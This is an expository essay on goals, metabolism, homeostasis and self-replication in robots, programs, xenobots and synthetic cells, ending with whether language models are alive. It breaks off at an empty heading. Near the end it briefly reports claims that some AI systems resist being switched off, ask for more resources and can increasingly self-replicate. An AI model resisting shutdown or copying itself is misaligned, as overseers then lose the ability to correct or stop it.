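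Suppose the robot moves toward the lamp 90% of the time, and U is 1 for moving closer and 0 for moving away. The best value of β is about 2.2, which gives the two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. MEG is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A robot that moved at random would score 0, and one that always moved toward the lamp would score 1, the highest possible score with two options. Watching the robot for longer makes the estimate more certain but does not raise the score.

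Multiplying the value of every outcome by ten doesn't change a system's score. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence, so nothing can have the goal of making the sun rise. If researchers don't know the goal, they can try many candidates and take the one with the highest score. They then need to guard against a trivial result, because any behaviour perfectly serves the "goal" of behaving in exactly that way. With MEG, they can avoid this by defining goals only in terms of outcomes, such as where the robot ends up, and not in terms of actions.

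MacDermott and colleagues have tested the measure only in small simulated environments. It also cannot distinguish the light-seeking agent from the device that moves toward the brighter side, because both make the same choices and so get the same score. For Dennett this isn't a defect if the two would also behave alike in other situations.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

The most common objection to this view is that it makes goals depend on who is explaining the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept this and say that whether something is an agent is observer-relative. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the chess computer's behaviour from its circuits, without needing the intentional stance. On this view, the computer would then have a goal when a human watched it but not when this observer did, which would be strange.

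The reply that all probabilities depend on an observer's assumptions is not enough. A doctor's estimate of whether a patient has malaria depends on what she already knows, but whether the patient has the parasite does not. On Dennett's view, there is no such fact about goals beyond how well attributing them works.

Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) that the patterns are in the world whether or not anyone uses them. He counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if nobody has found that description. Listing the robot's ten moves takes 10 bits. Given the hypothesis that the robot seeks the light, recording them takes only about 1.5 bits more. For a hundred moves in a row toward the lamp, the figures are 100 and 15 bits. Stating the hypothesis also takes bits, but only once, and the saving doesn't depend on anyone noticing it.

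He also imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from the motions of particles. A human overhears a woman on the phone agreeing that her husband will bring his boss home for dinner and pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but the human's success looks like a miracle to them. They don't see that the husband would have arrived with the wine even if he had taken another road or found the first shop closed.

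This is a good answer to the charge that goals are invented. Tugby requires that something in the world make claims about functions true, and the answer partly meets this requirement, because a pattern in how a thing behaves, and would behave in other circumstances, is part of the world. But on this view goals still depend to some extent on the observer. The length of a description depends partly on the language it is in, and Dennett accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, without any further fact to show that one of them is right. He would say the same about the cat at the mousehole if no experiment could distinguish between its possible goals.

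Critics also complain that the view attributes goals to too many things. It excludes lecterns and stones but includes chess computers and perhaps thermostats, and it can't exclude anything merely because of how it works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. If the table covered enough situations, the intentional stance would predict the machine as well as it predicts a person, although the machine never works anything out. Dennett could answer that no such table could exist in practice, so anything that behaves so flexibly must use a more efficient process. That is probably true, but then we seem to attribute goals to it partly because of that process, and not only because the predictions succeed.

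Jonas would object instead that predicting what a thing will do doesn't show that anything matters to it. We can reliably predict that a chess computer about to lose will search for moves that avoid defeat, but this doesn't imply that losing is bad for the computer. Dennett could accept this and still say that the computer is trying to win, as most people who play against it would.

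## Whether machines can have metabolism and homeostasis

On views that ground goals in metabolism or self-maintenance, a chess computer has no goals of its own, because losing does not damage it. A machine that had to keep itself going would be a harder case. Whether engineers have already built one depends on how broadly we define "metabolism".

### Three senses of metabolism

The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist. In a stronger sense, an individual has its own store of energy, which it uses to power its behaviour, and it dies when it can no longer refill the store. In the strongest sense, which is the one biologists normally mean, it also uses energy and matter to build and maintain its body.

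The weakest sense of metabolism, which requires only dependence on energy, is compatible with strong artificial life, the claim that a purely virtual creature in a computer could be literally alive. Christopher Langton, who helped to found the field of artificial life, described creating life in a virtual medium as its ultimate goal. Those who agree with him point out that virtual creatures need energy too, since cutting the computer's power destroys them and their whole world. They add that the other criteria for life, such as reproduction and evolution, concern organisation rather than materials. But dependence on energy is a very weak condition, since an active volcano also needs energy to exist, and Boden doesn't think that volcanoes metabolise.

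Many programs seem to satisfy the stronger condition of having an energy store. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, players raised small animals called norns. Each norn had a simulated brain of about 1,000 nerve cells and a body chemistry with 255 substances, including a stand-in for glucose. The game's main designer regarded norns as primitive forms of life. Boden replies that the game contains no actual glucose and so only simulates metabolism. The computer draws about the same amount of electricity whether a norn is starving or well fed, so the norn's "energy" does not power it.

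If metabolism means maintaining a body, strong artificial life is impossible, because a virtual creature has no body to maintain. Boden also excludes the robots of her time because, although they used real energy, their bodies were built in a workshop. She allows that a future machine could be alive if it had its own biochemistry, perhaps one not based on carbon. Her summary in *Alien life* (2003) excludes all non-biochemical robots.

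Boden's argument for requiring biochemistry is that an organism can't create matter from nothing, so it has to make the molecules of its body out of other molecules. It also has to store energy for times when none is available, convert it into a usable form, and get rid of the waste. This shows that maintaining a body is complicated, but not that the parts have to be molecules. A machine that smelted ore and cut its own replacement gears would also be building its body out of matter it had taken in.

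### Robots that recharge, eat and grow

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two battery-powered wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They wandered around the floor and recharged in a hutch marked by a bright light. A tortoise with a full battery turned away from bright light, but as the battery ran down it stopped turning away and drove into the hutch.

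The tortoises had a real store of energy, and Boden accepts that such robots would count as alive if storing energy were enough for life. But a tortoise with a flat battery was undamaged, and would work as before if someone recharged it a year later. An animal that runs out of energy can't usually be restarted, because it was using some of that energy to maintain its body.

The EcoBot robots, which Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues built in Bristol from the early 2000s, got their electricity from food. Bacteria in their microbial fuel cells broke down the food in a chamber without oxygen and passed electrons to an electrode. The electrons flowed through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, where they combined with oxygen. EcoBot-II ran for days on dead flies, but the current was so weak that the robot had to store charge and move in short bursts. EcoBot-III, completed in 2010, also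 collected its own food and expelled the waste, and ran for about a week.

This is closer to eating than plugging into a charger is, and the robot contained metabolism in the biologist's sense. But the metabolism belonged to the bacteria, which used part of the food to make more bacteria. None of the food became part of the robot, and nothing repaired the robot's pumps and motors as they wore out.

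More recently, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built robots designed to grow. The robots are made of identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, has its own battery and motors, and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at the ends let the bars join at almost any angle. Wyder and colleagues use "robot metabolism" to mean growth that meets two conditions. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with no physical help except from robots made of the same parts. It may receive only energy and material, and the material must consist of robots or robot parts.

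In the main demonstration, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle joined with the star to make a flat, diamond-shaped robot with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

Each stage could do something new. A single bar could only crawl back and forth, a triangle could steer around obstacles, and the diamond could get over a ledge 25 millimetres high. With its stick, the tetrahedron moved 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope than without it, because each step took 16 seconds instead of 36, even though the average step length fell from 0.27 to 0.20 of the robot's body length.

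The robots could also replace a part. A bar whose battery is nearly empty pulls in its magnets and lets go. In one trial the tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh bar, dropped the "dead" one, and toppled over twice to get into position. It was walking with the replacement about six minutes after the trial began.

The robots did become larger and more capable, but a person at a keyboard controlled them in every physical experiment. To estimate what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random. The flat diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but no run produced a tetrahedron. Even the human operator needed 37 attempts to learn how to make one, and the team adjusted the course during those attempts.

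The robots' use of ready-made parts doesn't by itself show that they lack metabolism, since people also have to get some of their amino acids ready-made from food. The difference is that a cell spends energy to join amino acids into proteins that can do things no amino acid can do alone, and it makes the machinery that joins them. A Truss Link is already a finished machine with a charged battery when the robot absorbs it, and the robot can't repair or recharge it.

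### Reward as a fall in drive

Homeostasis is easier to build than metabolism. A laptop that speeds up its fan as the processor warms is keeping an internal condition within a range. Animals also learn which actions will keep them in a good state. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes a theory of how they learn this, which can also be used to design machines that do the same.

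Instead of leaving an engineer to choose the reward, Keramati and Gutkin calculate it from the learner's internal state. They define a quantity called drive, which measures how far the internal variables are from their set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current value of a variable, such as body temperature, and h* is its set point. The modeller chooses n and m. An action's reward is the amount by which it lowers D.

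If n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive, D, is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that makes up the missing energy leaves only the water deficit, so D falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If the animal weren't thirsty, the reward for the same meal would be 3. A second meal of the same size would put its energy 3 units too high and raise D back to 5, for a reward of −1.

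Other values of n and m reproduce more of what psychologists have observed. If n is 4, m is 2 and only energy is low, D is the square of the shortage. One unit of food then gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5 when the animal is 3 units short, but only 1 when it is 1 unit short, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. The animal also avoids risk. When it is 3 units short, two units of food give a reward of 8, so an even chance of two units or nothing gives 4 on average, less than the 5 from one certain unit.

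Keramati and Gutkin proved that, as long as the learner discounts later rewards, collecting the most reward is the same as staying as close as possible to the set points over time. If r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is the discount,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The learner can't change its starting drive D₀, so it can increase the left side only by reducing the later drives on the right. This depends on discounting. Suppose one course of action takes the drive from 5 straight to 0, while another lets it rise to 8 before bringing it to 0. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 5 either way, because the larger drop from 8 offsets the earlier loss. With γ at 0.9, the direct course yields 5 and the detour yields −3 + 0.9 × 8 = 4.2.

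The theory also explains how animals prepare for disturbances. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response, which a simple thermostat can't learn.

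A peer reviewer for eLife, which published the theory, objected that people overeat and take drugs even though this doesn't keep their bodies stable. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive, so very tasty food can mislead it. This plausibly explains some overeating, but it means the reward depends on an estimate of the body's state, which can be wrong.

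Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review later work that combines the method with large neural networks. In one simulation, a program learned to move its whole body only because it had to reach food to control its internal state. The method has also worked on a physical robot. Yoshida and colleagues emphasise that the reward comes from inside the agent, but its designers still choose the variables and their set points.

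### Vulnerable machines

Some researchers think a machine must also be at risk before it can have goals of its own. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio complain that artificial intelligence researchers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) illustrates the complaint with a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten.

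Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a metal robot doesn't need to respond to small injuries, whereas a soft one could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to find its own ways of staying intact, and they think its signals of danger and safety could be equivalent to feelings. They also suggest that the robot would be safe for people if it shared others' feelings.

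None of this shows that the robot would feel anything, because a damage signal can start a repair without being unpleasant. The proposal is more convincing as an account of goals. A robot that repaired its own skin would do part of what Boden's strongest sense of metabolism requires, though someone would still have to supply the repair material and power.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used a simulation to test a version of the idea about sharing feelings. Two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. Only one of them, the "Possessor", can reach food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

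When the Possessor's reward depended only on its own drive, it rarely passed food and the runs were short. Letting it observe its partner's energy made little difference. When Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the Possessor's own, it shared food, and both agents usually lasted much longer. This supports Man and Damasio's view that a self-preserving machine would need something extra to make it helpful.

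The selfish Possessor also failed to preserve itself. Feeding its partner would have prolonged the run, and with it the Possessor's own existence in the simulation. But its reward depended only on changes in its energy level, so the end of the run didn't count as a loss, and it could keep its energy high without acting to survive.

Newer designs can have a related problem. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to an agent's objective whenever its energy, heat or mechanical strain leaves a preferred range, and suggests that success at a task then could not make up for severe internal damage. However, if the agent subtracts this penalty from its task reward, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any fixed amount of damage. For example, an agent that assigns a reward of 10 to a task and a penalty of 6 to the resulting damage will still do the task.

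### Regulating a body or a number

An experimenter can often find out whether a machine is regulating a part of itself or only a number by changing the number. If a simulated agent is low on energy, setting its energy variable to the ideal value removes the deficit completely, because the deficit was only a number. If a real robot's battery gauge is fixed at "full", the battery still drains, and the robot will drive past the charger and run out of power. Animals are like the robot in this respect, since a drug can take away an animal's hunger without nourishing it.

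Yoshida and Man make some of their simulated agents vulnerable, meaning that a poor internal state makes it harder for them to recover. An agent whose energy is below −0.7 can't move, and the run ends if it falls below −1. But a programmer could delete those two rules and the agent would keep moving with no energy, whereas no change to a robot's program would let it drive on an empty battery.

A robot that recharges itself is therefore regulating a real quantity, but it isn't maintaining itself as an organism does, because charging the battery doesn't renew the robot's wheels, its sensors or the battery itself. In an animal, glucose fuels the repair of the pancreas, which helps regulate glucose. Sims argues that an organism's concern for its own survival requires, among other things, parts that share a common fate. The parts of a cell decay together when its metabolism stops, whereas the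 camera of a broken robot may work for years.

People who think feedback is sufficient for having goals can already attribute goals to the recharging robot. For someone who follows Jonas, the robot has something to lose only in a limited sense, since it can stop moving but doesn't fall apart.

### A machine that would settle the matter

*Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* quotes a demanding definition of "basic autonomy" by the philosophers Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno. The definition requires a system to manage the matter and energy flowing through it so that it controls both its own construction and its exchanges with its surroundings.

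A machine that satisfied this definition would pass three tests that no robot described here could pass.

1. Engineers leave it with raw materials and a source of energy, but no spare parts or technicians, for much longer than its parts normally last. At the end it is still working, and it has made most of its current parts itself, including those of its sensors and controller.
2. They reduce its energy supply. It cuts back on other activities to save energy for repairs, and it does this before the shortage has damaged it, as Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity requires.
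3. They change the limits stored in its program. If the new limits are wrong, the machine begins to break down, which shows that the right limits depend on its body and not only on what a programmer chose.

If a machine made of metal and plastic passed all three tests, it would be hard to deny that it had metabolism just because it had no biochemistry. Anyone who thinks goals come from metabolic need would then have to attribute goals to the machine or say what else an organism has that the machine lacks. The tests wouldn't show that a machine must pass them to have goals.

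Chemists have proposed chemical robots as one candidate. *Tracing a new path in the field of AI and robotics* describes robots that would consist of molecules inside a membrane, with units for sensing, processing information and acting, and a metabolic unit to power them. They could work inside the body, for example by releasing a drug where it is needed. Such a robot might well meet the criteria, but it would be so much like a cell that we could learn little from it about other machines.

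A machine made of ordinary engineering materials would be more informative. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, plans a Moon factory that would extract materials from the ground and make all the parts for a copy of itself. Electric motors are among the hardest parts to make, and Ellery's group has made progress in 3D-printing them from basic materials. The plan is mainly about copying, but a factory that could make motors for its copy could also replace its own.

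## Whether programs, robots and built cells reproduce

A Moon factory that copied itself would need instructions for making all its parts, and its copy would need the same instructions. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could both follow such instructions and copy them. Researchers have since made programs, clusters of cells and bacteria that multiply, but these differ in how much of the copy they make themselves and in whether their offspring inherit changes. The first difference matters a great deal if goals come from self-maintenance, while the second matters more if goals come from a history of selection.

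### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has four parts. The constructor builds any machine that a description specifies, as long as it has a supply of components. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller runs the constructor and the copier in the right order. The description specifies the other three parts but not itself.

1. The controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
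2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which makes a duplicate.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

The machine therefore uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. If it only followed the instructions, it would build a machine without a description, which could not reproduce. Adding a description of the description would not help, because the longer text would need its own description, and so on endlessly. Copying avoids this regress because the copier doesn't have to interpret the description, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. But copying alone would produce a second description with no machine to carry it out.

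Cells use DNA in both ways. Ribosomes and other machinery make proteins according to its sequence, and a separate set of enzymes copies it before the cell divides. Von Neumann described his scheme several years before biologists discovered the structure of DNA.

The scheme also explains how offspring can inherit changes. Suppose the description includes a drill that plays no part in reproduction. If the copier makes a mistake in the section about the drill, all the machine's descendants will have a different drill. But if the drill itself gets bent, the offspring will still have a straight one. A mistake in the section about the constructor will often leave the new machine unable to build anything.

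Von Neumann worked out the details for a pattern on a grid of squares that can each be in any of 29 states. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), systems of this kind have a fairly simple, general rule for each square, and the pattern itself contains the constructor. For a physical machine, Ellery suggests using a 3D printer as the constructor and copying the data from one magnetic memory to another by induction.

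Ellery describes a much simpler case of replication, an experiment with plastic pieces that float in a fluid and contain magnets whose strength depends on temperature. The pieces join into double strands when the fluid is cool. Warming the fluid separates the strands, and each single strand then acts as a template for a new partner. The strands copy an arrangement, but the surroundings supply the finished pieces and the temperature changes that drive the process.

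### Tierra and Avida

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and ran it on a virtual computer called Tierra. The program measured its own length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and started the copy running separately. Tierra introduced random errors and, when the memory filled up, removed programs, usually the oldest first. Ray gave the programs no task, but they competed for memory and processing time.

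Some mutants were only 45 instructions long. They had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Ray called them parasites. With less to copy, they multiplied quickly while hosts were common, but they could not multiply without them. Later mutants resisted the parasites, and some used the parasites' processing time to copy their own code.

Ray had designed none of this, so Tierra is good evidence that programs can inherit variations and undergo selection. It is weaker evidence that they build their own copies. The ancestor copied its instructions but not the processor that carried them out, and a parasite also depended on a neighbour for the copying, rather as a virus depends on its host cell. The processor could reasonably be compared to the laws of chemistry, which no organism makes either. But Tierra's built-in operations also include reserving memory and starting a new program,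 which carry out much of the process of reproduction. In von Neumann's grid, the pattern had to perform the corresponding steps itself.

Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written ancestor, but experimenters can give a program extra processing time for doing calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. They started 50 populations from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logical operations. A program that performed one of nine operations ran faster, by a factor of 2 for the simplest and 32 for the hardest. The hardest, called EQU, compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their digits match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. To perform it, a program had to use a more basic operation at least five times and combine the results.

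EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded, and it evolved in none of them. The simpler operations had evidently been useful steps towards it. This is unusually clear evidence that an ability spread because of what it did, since the researchers could remove the benefits and repeat the experiment.

Neither system has shown open-ended adaptation. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, takes this to mean that living things can keep producing novelty as they respond to a changing environment. In the 2003 experiment, a population that performed all nine operations had no more rewarded operations to evolve. Tierra had no list of rewarded operations, but its environment was simple. Stepney also requires autopoiesis and agency for life, and she concludes that no virtual system yet meets all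 three requirements.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the designers of Avida had to write the first self-copying program themselves. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started instead with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In their main system, BFF, only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result, and separates the halves. A running program can overwrite itself or its partner, but nothing in the system rewards copying.

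Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected this by compressing all the programs together, because a collection full of copies compresses much better than random bytes do. A typical self-copier was a short loop that copied one byte into the other half, then moved to the next byte. One copied itself backwards, but the copy was identical because the program read the same in both directions.

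The researchers then tested whether the self-copiers had been there from the start. Self-copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs stopped after 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs of the same length that began with one hand-written self-copier. Turning off random mutation made little difference to how often self-copiers took over in the long runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

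Two of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a self-copier in *BFF* as soon as it appears, even if it later dies out. The test has a program copy itself onto random bytes five times in a row and measures how much of it is reliably preserved. They compared BFF with several ways of generating programs at random.

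| Source of the programs | Average number tested before finding a self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions one program length apart. The last two recipes therefore rely on what the researchers already knew about self-copiers. When all bytes were equally likely, random generation was about six times slower than BFF. But if such simple adjustments easily beat interaction, interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-copiers. Knierim and colleagues got a similar result when they changed only one byte in 200 at each step, at the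 low end of what BFF does. With the best recipe, they found one self-copier per 1.9 million programs tested.

They also prevented programs from building longer and longer copied pieces out of shorter ones. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly, but no longer took over. They therefore need interaction to spread, since a program that never interacts with another has nothing to copy itself onto.

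How readily self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the programming language. In one variant of the language Forth, a single byte is enough to copy itself, and self-copiers took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long. They changed the language to allow one of 25 bytes, but none arose in billions of executions. Any particular string of 25 bytes comes up about once in 10⁶⁰ random attempts, so even if a vast number of different strings would work, one is unlikely to arise by chance alone. Hand-written self-copiers spread readily in both versions, so the difficulty is in producing the first one.

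Once self-copiers exist, they can inherit variations and compete. On a simulated Z80, a 1970s processor, programs that copied whole blocks of memory at once often replaced an earlier generation. This looks like selection for better copying. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe their evidence of more complex dynamics as anecdotal and leave open how much complexity such systems can produce. The programs rely on their surroundings more than Ray's did, because the system provides both the processor and a ready-made space for the copy.

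### Xenobots

Michael Levin's laboratory has also worked on xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form spheres of about 3,000 cells. Within days the spheres grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that let them swim. The researchers then put 12 spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into new swimming spheres.

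No new spheres formed in dishes without parents, so the parents' movement was necessary. But the process stopped after one generation in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller and fewer each time, until they were too small to swim. The process also depended on the researchers, who moved the offspring to a new dish, supplied more loose cells, and chose the largest spheres for the next round.

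To make the process last longer, Kriegman and colleagues used a program that simulated xenobots of different shapes, kept the shapes that produced the most generations, and varied them. The best design they could make was a C shape, whose opening collects loose cells. In three trials, real xenobots carved into this shape produced two, three and four generations, and their first offspring were also larger. The first trial ended early because of a fungal infection.

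Those offspring were spheres, however. The carved parents gave them a larger starting size but did not pass on the shape that had produced it. The parents also did not pass on their genes, because every cell in the offspring came from the supply of loose cells. A mutation in a parent would therefore disappear when that parent died. Kriegman and colleagues note that xenobots have no clear counterparts to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and description.

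The xenobots do part of the building by gathering cells, but the cells do most of it by sticking together, growing cilia, and running their own metabolism. Whether this counts as reproduction depends on how strictly we use the word. A new individual of roughly the same kind appears because of what the parents did, but there is no inherited variation for selection to act on, and the process has always stopped within a few generations.

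### Cells with a designed genome

Bacteria with designed genomes reproduce much more fully. In 2010 a team led by the biologist Craig Venter made a slightly altered copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and put it into an existing bacterial cell. As the cell's descendants divided, some contained only the synthetic genome, and the team killed the rest with an antibiotic. Peng and colleagues object that this makes life from life, not from non-living matter. In von Neumann's terms, the team made the description, the genome, but relied on an existing cell as the constructor that could use it.

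The team then removed genes that the cell could do without, reducing the total from 901 to 473. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has a smaller genome than any known natural cell that can reproduce on its own. Its designers still don't know exactly what 149 of its genes do. *Trimming the genomic fat* gives its doubling time as about 180 minutes, compared with about 60 for the cell with the full synthetic genome. At those rates, a day of unlimited growth would turn one JCVI-syn3.0 cell into 256 cells, and one cell with the full genome into nearly 17 million.

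The minimal cell also divided strangely. Pelletier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, filmed the cells in tiny chambers that protected them from currents in the liquid. Cells with the full genome were round and about 400 nanometres across, while those with the minimal genome formed branching threads, strings of beads, and masses more than 10 micrometres wide. Some threads contained several copies of the genome, which suggests that the cells were copying their DNA without completing a division. The population still grew, but it was sometimes hard to tell where one individual ended and another began.

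Pelletier and colleagues found that a version with 19 of the deleted genes, called JCVI-syn3A, divided almost normally. They then added these genes back to JCVI-syn3.0 in different combinations. Adding only a group of three adjacent genes, two of which were already known to be involved in cell division, did not help. The cells also needed four genes that make membrane-associated proteins whose exact function is unknown. Removing any one of the seven brought back the irregular shapes.

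That doesn't mean all seven genes are indispensable for division in general. JCVI-syn3A kept its nearly normal shape when Pelletier and colleagues deleted the group of three, presumably because some of its 12 other restored genes compensated. Even in so simple a cell, reproduction depends on interactions among many genes rather than on a single division mechanism.

The minimal cell grows in a rich liquid that supplies many nutrients it cannot make, including lipids for its membrane. Its wild relatives get these nutrients from the animals they infect. Ellery mentions an estimate that an artificial cell could survive with only 151 genes, partly by leaving out the enzymes that make lipids and other small molecules, but nobody has built one. A cell with fewer genes needs more from its surroundings. Still, the minimal cell uses the molecules it takes in to make its own proteins, ribosomes and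 DNA, whereas a xenobot's surroundings supply whole living cells.

The minimal cell can also evolve. *Evolution of a minimal cell* reports an experiment in which populations of the minimal cell and of its ancestor, which has the full genome, grew for 2,000 generations. Each population had more than 10 million cells, enough for mutations to hit every position in the genome more than 250 times. Removing almost half the genes had reduced the maximum growth rate by 57%, but the growth rates of both kinds of cell then rose at a similar speed. An experiment of this length cannot show whether the adaptation would continue indefinitely.

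### Which results support the selection view

The selected-effects theory requires inherited variation and selection, which Tierra and Avida both provide. It does not matter whether a system built its own copy or relied on its surroundings, or whether selection is open-ended. Under this theory, the Tierra parasites' use of a neighbour's copying code has a function, and so do the logical operations in Avida.

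In BFF, the first self-copier's loop has no selected effect because no earlier program was selected for having it. The same is true of the swimming of the first bacterium to detect a new sugar. The loop can have a selected effect in later programs that inherit it. Researchers could test this by tracing a family of self-copiers and checking whether changes to the loop die out while changes to unused bytes persist.

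The xenobots' ability to gather cells has no selected effect, since it arose without selection and they don't inherit it from their parents. The C shape is more complicated. Simulated ancestors with similar shapes outcompeted others because they gathered cells well, but a person then shaped the real xenobots with surgical tools. Defenders of the theory would have to decide whether a designer can pass on a function from a simulation to a physical object.

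AI agents may also become able to copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has found that success rates on tests of some capabilities needed for self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Copying alone would not satisfy the selection view, because exact copies provide no variation for selection to act on.

Having a function is also not enough for having a goal. A copying loop in BFF has a function once selection has maintained it, but it runs the same way whatever happens around it. The selection view would get much stronger support from a population of programs that began by moving at random and evolved to seek out something they needed to multiply. Researchers would have to show that the searching spread because it helped the programs' ancestors find that thing, and that it gradually disappears when finding it no longer brings an advantage. They would also have to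 show that the programs' other traits mostly work toward the same end, since Okasha's condition of unity of purpose applies to programs as well as organisms.

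## Whether language models meet the criteria for life

The programs in Tierra copied themselves and evolved but could do little else. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write essays and computer code but don't normally copy themselves. Two writers nevertheless argued in 2026 that AI systems of this kind are alive or becoming so.

### Two arguments that AI is alive

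In *A New Form Of Life*, Haseltine (2026) defines life by reproduction, variation, selection, and the use of energy from the environment. He points out that none of these requires carbon, cells or a nervous system. He thinks AI systems already have all four properties, and that a second form of life is therefore taking shape in the world's data centres. Walker, in *AI Is Life*, also calls AI life, but on the grounds that technology in general is life and not an artificial replacement for it.

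Haseltine argues that AI can count as alive even though it depends on hardware and electricity that people provide. He compares it to a virus. A chemist can make a viral genome from ordinary chemicals, and the strand does nothing by itself. Inside a cell, it directs the cell's machinery to make copies, some copies contain errors, and some variants spread. Haseltine counts viruses as alive for this reason. He adds that people would die without air, food and the Earth's magnetic field, so he sees AI's need for data centres as another case of life depending on its surroundings.

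Xabi Uribe-Etxebarria, who runs the Spanish AI company Sherpa.ai, defines life without requiring reproduction. In an interview with Infobae about his book *Vita*, he says that a living system must be able to predict and to act with its own agency, and must tend to preserve its own existence. He doubts that life has to be organic, and cites the chemist Robert Shapiro, who asked how we would define mammals if the only one we knew was the zebra. In his view, early assistants such as Siri could only predict, but newer systems also plan, and some are beginning to resist being switched off, ask for more resources, or try to keep a task going.

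### What the individual would be

It isn't obvious which thing would be alive if a language model were alive. One candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training and stored in a file. Another is a running instance, a computer's use of those weights for one conversation or task. A third is the product line, the series of models that a company releases under one name. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) face the same difficulty in *Transforming Agency* when they ask what "the system" is. It could be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is computing.

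Haseltine's four properties are spread across weights, instances and product lines. Engineers copy weights, but the copies are exact. Instances use energy but leave no descendants. Product lines change over time, and customers prefer some to others. This division doesn't by itself disqualify language models, since a population of rabbits evolves while individual rabbits eat. However, the rabbits that eat also breed and differ from one another in heritable ways.

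The best candidate for something similar is a particular version of the weights. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights. People adapt these by further training, and others adapt the results. Each version inherits most of its numbers from an earlier one and can pass on its own changes, and popular versions have more descendants. This is real inheritance and selection, so Haseltine's claim is more than a metaphor.

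### What a model regulates and builds

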